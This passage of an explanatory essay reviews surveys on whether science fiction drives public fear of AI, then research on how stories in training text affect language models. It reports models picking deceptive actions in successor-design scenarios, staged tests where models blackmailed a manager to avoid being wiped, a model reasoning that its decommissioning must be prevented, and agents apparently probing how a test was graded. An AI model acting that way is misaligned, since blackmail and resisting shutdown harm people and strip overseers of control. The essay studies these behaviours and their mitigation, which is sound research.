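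The fans in this experiment disliked autonomous weapons, while those in the Delaware survey liked AI. The same person could hold both views, enjoying the idea of a robot companion but not wanting robots to decide whom to kill.

An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that support for a ban did not depend on whether its advocates were called the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear that people already had. The phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign, so it may influence editors more than the public.

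These experiments cannot rule out an earlier influence. If *The Terminator* had already frightened most Americans by 1990, a reminder decades later would add little, even though the fear came from the film. But when people in Young and Carpenter's survey explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and tactical reasons instead.

### A picture of Skynet

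The 2020 survey also contained an experiment, which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, describe. All 1,936 participants read a short definition of AI. Chance then decided which text and which pictures came with it:

- The text said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, or that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", nearly Stephen Hawking's words. Some people read both statements and some read neither.
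- The pictures showed the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, two friendly real robots, or two menacing film AIs (Skynet with a Terminator, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films). Some people saw no picture.

Participants then rated their support for developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it). The pictures alone made no significant difference. People who read the hopeful text averaged 2.59 and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, but neither group differed significantly from the 2.50 average of people who read no statement.

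The combination of picture and text mattered more. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the warning about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful text. Part of that gap is luck, because the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if no text or picture had any effect. But the overall pattern was stronger than chance would usually produce.

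Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people were unsure how to interpret the pictures without a text. Editors who illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator are using the combination that did worst for AI. But the participants saw a still picture once, and nobody measured how long the effect lasted. A two-hour film with a plot might have a stronger effect.

Expectations can change how people see a machine. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which what people were told about a chatbot's motives affected how they treated it and how trustworthy they found it. But the researchers described the chatbot to them directly, so the result does not show that films have the same effect.

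### Six months later

Brewer's team questioned 1,205 of the participants again in the autumn of 2020. They found no significant relationship between viewing science fiction in March and a change in support for AI by the autumn, although frequent viewers should have turned against AI more than other people did if science fiction makes people afraid of it. People who followed technology news became somewhat more favorable toward AI, perhaps because 55% of the stories in a sample of that year's coverage presented it as progress and 33% as a danger.

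Science fiction seemed to affect support only in combination with other habits, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The table shows the level of support that the researchers' statistical model predicted for the second interview, on the same scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habit | People who did not watch science fiction | Regular viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Never followed technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
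| Regularly followed it | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talked about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talked about it | 2.48 | 1.77 |

The researchers' explanation is that hopeful news made the frightening films seem exaggerated, while people who talked about films mostly discussed the frightening ones. That may be right, but they did not ask participants what they talked about. These combinations also explained less than one percentage point of the differences in people's later attitudes. Six months is also a short time, and most participants had been watching films for decades before the first interview.

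### Which films seem realistic

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) began with focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin, where film students, computer science students and staff watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Her* and other works. Only one participant thought a doomsday like the Terminator's was realistic, and that person expected it to happen differently. In the participant's scenario, which is much closer to Stuart Russell's coffee robot than to Skynet, a machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another might burn up the world by accident while trying to "optimize some product".

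The team then surveyed 1,222 Americans. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Only 228 respondents believed this, while 624 thought AI could replace human jobs.

By the counts in Nader and colleagues' paper, 24% of people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically believed in a possible AI takeover, compared with 19% of those who thought it does not. They report this link as significant, but on those counts alone, chance could easily explain such a small gap. The people who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which doesn't fit well with the idea that films had frightened them. Belief in a takeover could also be the cause, since someone who already expects machines to take over will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic.

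More recent work has not settled the question. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI researchers did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. The study leaves to future research whether media exposure causes people's views. The evidence so far rules out the simplest version of the claim, that a reminder of a killer robot is enough to turn most people against AI, but a slow effect that begins in childhood is still possible.

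### Borrowed images

More plausibly, people fear AI for other reasons and use films to describe the fear. For example, the Minnesota truck driver who worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks went on to mention *The Terminator*. In a student thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev found that hopeful and frightening descriptions of AI had little effect on participants' opinions, but their comments suggested that threatening computers and killer robots from films gave them a basis for understanding AI.

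FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) also takes this middle position. The institute, which studies how people think about social issues, found several habits of thought that make AI hard to understand. It attributes them partly to talk of robots taking over, but also to deeper beliefs about intelligence, humanity and technology.

The Delaware survey allows a rough check because it asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, compared with 14 out of 622 (about 2%) in the British survey. Some danger was mentioned by 13%, and only 1% mentioned both science fiction and danger. People who named a film were no less favorable toward AI than others, and frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely to mention dangers. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention dangers,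 but they were also more likely to mention benefits.

Most people who thought of a danger did not name a film with it. But many answers were only a word or two, and someone who wrote "robots taking over" may have been picturing a film. The survey therefore supports the idea that films are not the main source of fear more strongly than the idea that they supply its images.

Films could affect what people fear about AI even if they don't make people more afraid. Someone who pictures AI as a conscious robot may watch for signs of anger and overlook a program that is miscalculating welfare debts. This picture may be fairly easy to change, at least briefly. In a test for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants answered questions before and after reading a definition of AI. The two best definitions made readers more aware that AI detects patterns and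 less inclined to think of it as sentient.

### Stories as training text

A large language model is first trained on text that includes film plots, novels, news and AI safety papers, then trained further to become a chatbot. If someone tells the model before this second stage that it is an AI assistant, and asks what it will do when its owners decide to replace it, the model will produce whatever answer its training text makes likely for such a character. If the AIs in that text usually lie and fight back, the answer may describe doing the same.

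Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" and report the first controlled study of it. They compared four versions of a fairly small language model, which differed mainly in what they had read about AI:

1. The *unfiltered* version learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
2. For the *filtered* version, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or showed nonhuman minds such as HAL in a bad light. This was about 9% of the main training text, and they filled the gap by repeating other documents.
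3. A third version got the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AIs that behave badly. These came to about 1% of the total.
4. The last version got about as many documents about AIs that behave well in the same kinds of situation.

Other language models wrote the extra documents in many forms, including news articles, research papers, science fiction and plot summaries.

The researchers then gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, the AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to its developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and deceive the people who check. The researchers based this situation on a passage in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about humans losing control of AI.

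The researchers used two sets of questions. The first came from articles and similar sources, and the extra documents described situations like those in these questions. The second came from textbooks, and the researchers made no documents to match it. The table shows how often each version picked the misaligned action.

| Version | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
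| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two possible answers, so a model that picked at random would be misaligned half the time. The version trained on thousands of extra documents about bad AIs for each question did about as badly as that, and on the textbook questions the documents made no difference. This is weak evidence that more bad examples make a model worse. The drop in misalignment to 9% is far larger, and the drop to 6% on questions without matching documents makes it unlikely that the model had only memorized answers.

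The filtered version picked the misaligned action much less often than the unfiltered one, which is the best evidence that existing text about AI does harm. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, both fiction such as HAL's story and warnings from safety researchers, so the comparison can't show whether the fiction or the warnings were responsible.

Tice and colleagues next trained all four versions to act as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered version still picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the version with good examples picked it 9% of the time. The version with bad examples now did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. But some of the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end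 of the first stage of training.

The experiment has other limits. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Their models were far weaker than the leading ones and only chose between written options rather than acting. The good examples also did not protect a model against the effect Jan Betley and colleagues discovered, in which training on insecure code leads to malicious answers on other subjects.

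### Blackmail in a staged test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that leading models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in staged tests. In one version, a model with the goal of serving American interests worked through a company's email. The emails showed that a manager called Kyle was about to have the model wiped and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

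*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from doing this. One method, similar to the experiment with well-behaved AIs, was to train a model on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

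That result is a measurement, but the researchers' explanation for the blackmail is a hypothesis. They think Anthropic's safety training left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not teach Claude how to behave as an agent that can send emails and take other actions. Under this hypothesis, Claude faced an unfamiliar situation and fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave. The researchers are less confident about where it learned this, but say the source was "most likely" science fiction. They mainly blame Anthropic's own training, so citing the report as proof that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail reverses its emphasis.

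Some evidence fits the hypothesis. In another staged test, about sabotaging cancer research, a Claude model behaved worse when the researchers gave it a different name, as if it were playing another character. But nobody trained a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail Kyle. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but this does not prove that bad stories caused it, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

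Training without any stories worked at least as well. Across three staged tests, a Claude model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced this only to 15%, but when the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. This supports their view that the safety training had a gap, but it does little to show where the bad behavior originally came from.

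The models' own explanations don't settle the matter either. One model wrote that it had to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", which is the coffee robot's reason for disabling its off switch. The model could have written the same sentence whether it worked this reason out from its goal or repeated it from the many stories and papers in which an AI reasons this way.

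The study by Tice's team supports the general idea that text about AI affects models' behavior, but it can't fill this gap because its models were too weak to act as agents. Anthropic thinks its own safety training failed when models were acting as agents.

Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the stories have to show good "mental health", as theirs did, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's smaller models, and other companies may get different results. Newer Claude models have scored 0% on these tests, but the researchers cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations that the tests don't cover.

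They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. This exception matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how a test was graded, and better stories might not have stopped them.

### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

The evidence does not justify giving up writing about AI risk, although some people who do it now worry that they are making the risk worse. The documents about bad AIs in Tice's experiment contained about as much text as 40,000 novels, yet they raised one score only from 45% to 51% and left the other unchanged. One more novel about a murderous AI is therefore unlikely to matter. The researchers leave open whether a fixed amount of text might be enough to influence a much larger model, so the result is reassuring but doesn't guarantee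 that such writing is harmless.

Silence about AI's dangers would also do harm, since people can't prepare for a danger that nobody describes. The Royal Society accepts that exaggerated fears can lead to misinformed debate, but it considers controlling public stories about AI neither achievable nor desirable. It would prefer a wider range of stories and authors.

Developers are in a much better position than writers to fix the problem, because they decide what their models are trained on and don't need anyone to stop publishing. In Tice's experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing every mention of AI, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added them only in the last tenth of the first stage of training. Scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

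Writers can help by writing stories about well-behaved AIs. A group called Hyperstition has supplied Tice's team with hundreds of thousands of them for some of the team's experiments. Things can still go wrong in these stories. Many of the artificial documents that worked so well describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and Anthropic's stories also explain why the AI acts as it does. A thriller, for example, could feature an AI that has a good reason to lie to its crew but tells them the truth.

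The case for keeping certain technical details out of training text is stronger. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussions of how people monitor an AI's reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. They suggest that developers filter out especially harmful discussions, so that researchers could still publish them for human readers.
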